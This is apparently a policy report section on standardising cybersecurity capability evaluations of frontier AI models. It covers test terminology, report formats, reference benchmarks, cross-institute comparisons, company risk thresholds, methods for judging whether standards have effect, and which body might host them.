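1. **Names.** The Forum distinguishes five methods: hacking puzzles, simulated networks, benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials. It also lists what to test, from gathering information about a target to moving through its network. Work could stall over whether to sort tests by skill or by stage of attack. The Forum's list mixes the two, since "tool usage" is a skill that an attacker needs at many stages.
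2. **Report format.** McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. Reports would also need to state the agent's tools, its token limit and whether anyone defended the network. Companies may refuse to publish details that would help attackers, so this step depends on finding an outside body that they trust to check them.
3. **Reference tasks.** The Forum lists nine benchmarks that its members have cited. Only one member cites each of seven of them. Three members cite Cybench, and three cite SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix ordinary software faults. A custodian could choose a common set, but it would run into trouble if models solved the tasks faster than it could pay experts to write new ones.
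4. **Comparisons.** The third joint exercise shows that institutes can share hacking tests of open models. For unreleased models, developers would have to give several institutes access to the same version, and all of them would need equally secure test environments. Either condition could hold up a comparison for months.
5. **Uncertainties.** Evaluators would have to agree how to count a model that breaks in once in ten attempts, or report its score under more than one rule. A harder problem is that simulated networks usually have no human defenders, and no calculation from the test results can say how much that matters.
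6. **Thresholds.** The companies broadly agree on two dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and one that carries out a whole attack by itself. Their wording differs. As of January 2026, Amazon's threshold referred to a "moderately skilled actor", and Microsoft's "high" level to a low-to-medium skilled one. Meta's concerned an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, while OpenAI's "high" level included automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The Forum admits that nobody has defined "significant" help or "state of the art" security. Agreement could fail here even if every earlier step had succeeded, because companies and governments may accept different levels of risk.

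### Whether a standard has any effect

A committee can publish a standard that changes nothing, so counting published standards doesn't measure success. In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) proposes studying standards as economists study job training or aid programmes. The evaluators first write down how the standard is supposed to work. For a report format, experts' time is an input, drafting is an activity, the published text is an output, and developers' use of the format is the outcome. The goal might be better decisions about releases.

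They then estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the standard. One method, difference in differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among others. Here are invented figures for the average gap between two evaluators' scores on the same model:

| | Before the standard | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who adopt it | 12 points | 5 points | −7 |
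| Other evaluators | 11 points | 8 points | −3 |

effect = −7 − (−3) = −4 points

A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 7 points to the standard, even though evaluators were improving anyway. The calculation assumes that adopters would otherwise have improved only as much as non-adopters. This assumption is doubtful if the most careful evaluators adopt first, a form of self-selection that Lane warns about.

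Adoption is difficult to measure. Lane suggests counting downloads, purchases and citations, surveying possible users, and checking whether published documents follow the standard. For STREAM, someone could repeat Reed and colleagues' check on newer model reports. Ideally, the evaluators would come from outside the standards body and collect their first data before a standard appears.

When Lane wrote, nobody had applied this approach to standards of any kind. AI has only a handful of leading developers, which may be too few for a reliable estimate, and Lane accepts that a full evaluation will sometimes be impossible. The final benefits may also take many years to appear, as in agricultural research, where returns most often took 11 to 20 years. For AI tests, the gap between evaluators' scores is a more practical measure, because each new comparison updates it.

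### Three possible hosts

| | Formal committee | Network of government institutes | Industry forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | ISO/IEC's SC 42 | the International Network | the Frontier Model Forum |
| Who takes part | national bodies, which vote | nine countries and the EU | AI developers |
| Access to models | none of its own | open models, and others by agreement | members build them |
| Main strength | recorded objections, appeals and a text that laws can cite | can run the same test in several countries | knows the models and can revise its texts quickly |
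| Main weakness | slow, with little work on measurement | members also pursue national interests | members have a stake in the results |

SC 42 would be a poor place to start, because a committee can't discover by voting that two teams extracted answers differently. According to a NIST plan that Lane quotes, "relatively few" of SC 42's projects focused on measurement. However, SC 42 has the best claim to speak for many countries, including China, which has a vote in ISO but is not in the International Network.

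The Network has already found such differences, so it is the best host for comparisons. It is less neutral than a scientific body, since NIST has said its centre will continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. An industry forum can draft names and describe realistic attacks sooner than either of the others. It shouldn't keep the reference tasks or set the limits, because its members would then control the tests of their own models.

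The Forum could therefore give its terms for cyber tests to the Network, whose members would try them out in a comparison and correct them. SC 42 could then standardise the terms that remain. Choosing the custodian is harder. A government institute can protect secret tasks, but foreign governments may not trust it, while a non-profit would need long-term funding that doesn't come from the developers it helps to test.
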